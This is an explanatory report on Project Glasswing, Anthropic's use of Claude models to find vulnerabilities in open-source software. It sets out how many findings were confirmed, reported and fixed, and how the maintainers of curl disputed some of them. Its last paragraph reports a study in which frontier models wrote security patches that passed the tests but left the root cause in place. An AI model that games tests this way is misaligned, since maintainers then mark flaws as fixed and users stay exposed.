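Finding a flaw protects people only once somebody repairs it. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses Claude models to search important software for vulnerabilities. Nearly all of these are presumably honest mistakes, but a planted flaw that Claude found would have to wait for repair in the same way. On 2 November, Anthropic's published counts for its open-source findings were as follows.

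| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a released fix | 629 |

Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the reported flaws. Anthropic says that human checking limits how quickly it can report flaws. To speed up reporting, it sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside check, in some cases because they had asked for unchecked findings. Those maintainers have to work out for themselves which reports are wrong.

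VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account, counting only 217 flaws as fixed. It reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, while the number fixed rose by 15. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number better measures how many flaws have a fix, but even by that count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws have no known fix. Some of the reports are recent, and fixes take time.

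The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. But according to VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, the developers of the widely used download tool curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner weren't vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

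AI could also write the repairs, but a repair that passes the tests may still be unsafe. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known way to exploit a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added code that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause. Six difficult cases don't show how models do on simpler flaws, and both models now have successors. But if maintainers accept an incomplete repair, they may mark the flaw as fixed and stop looking for it.
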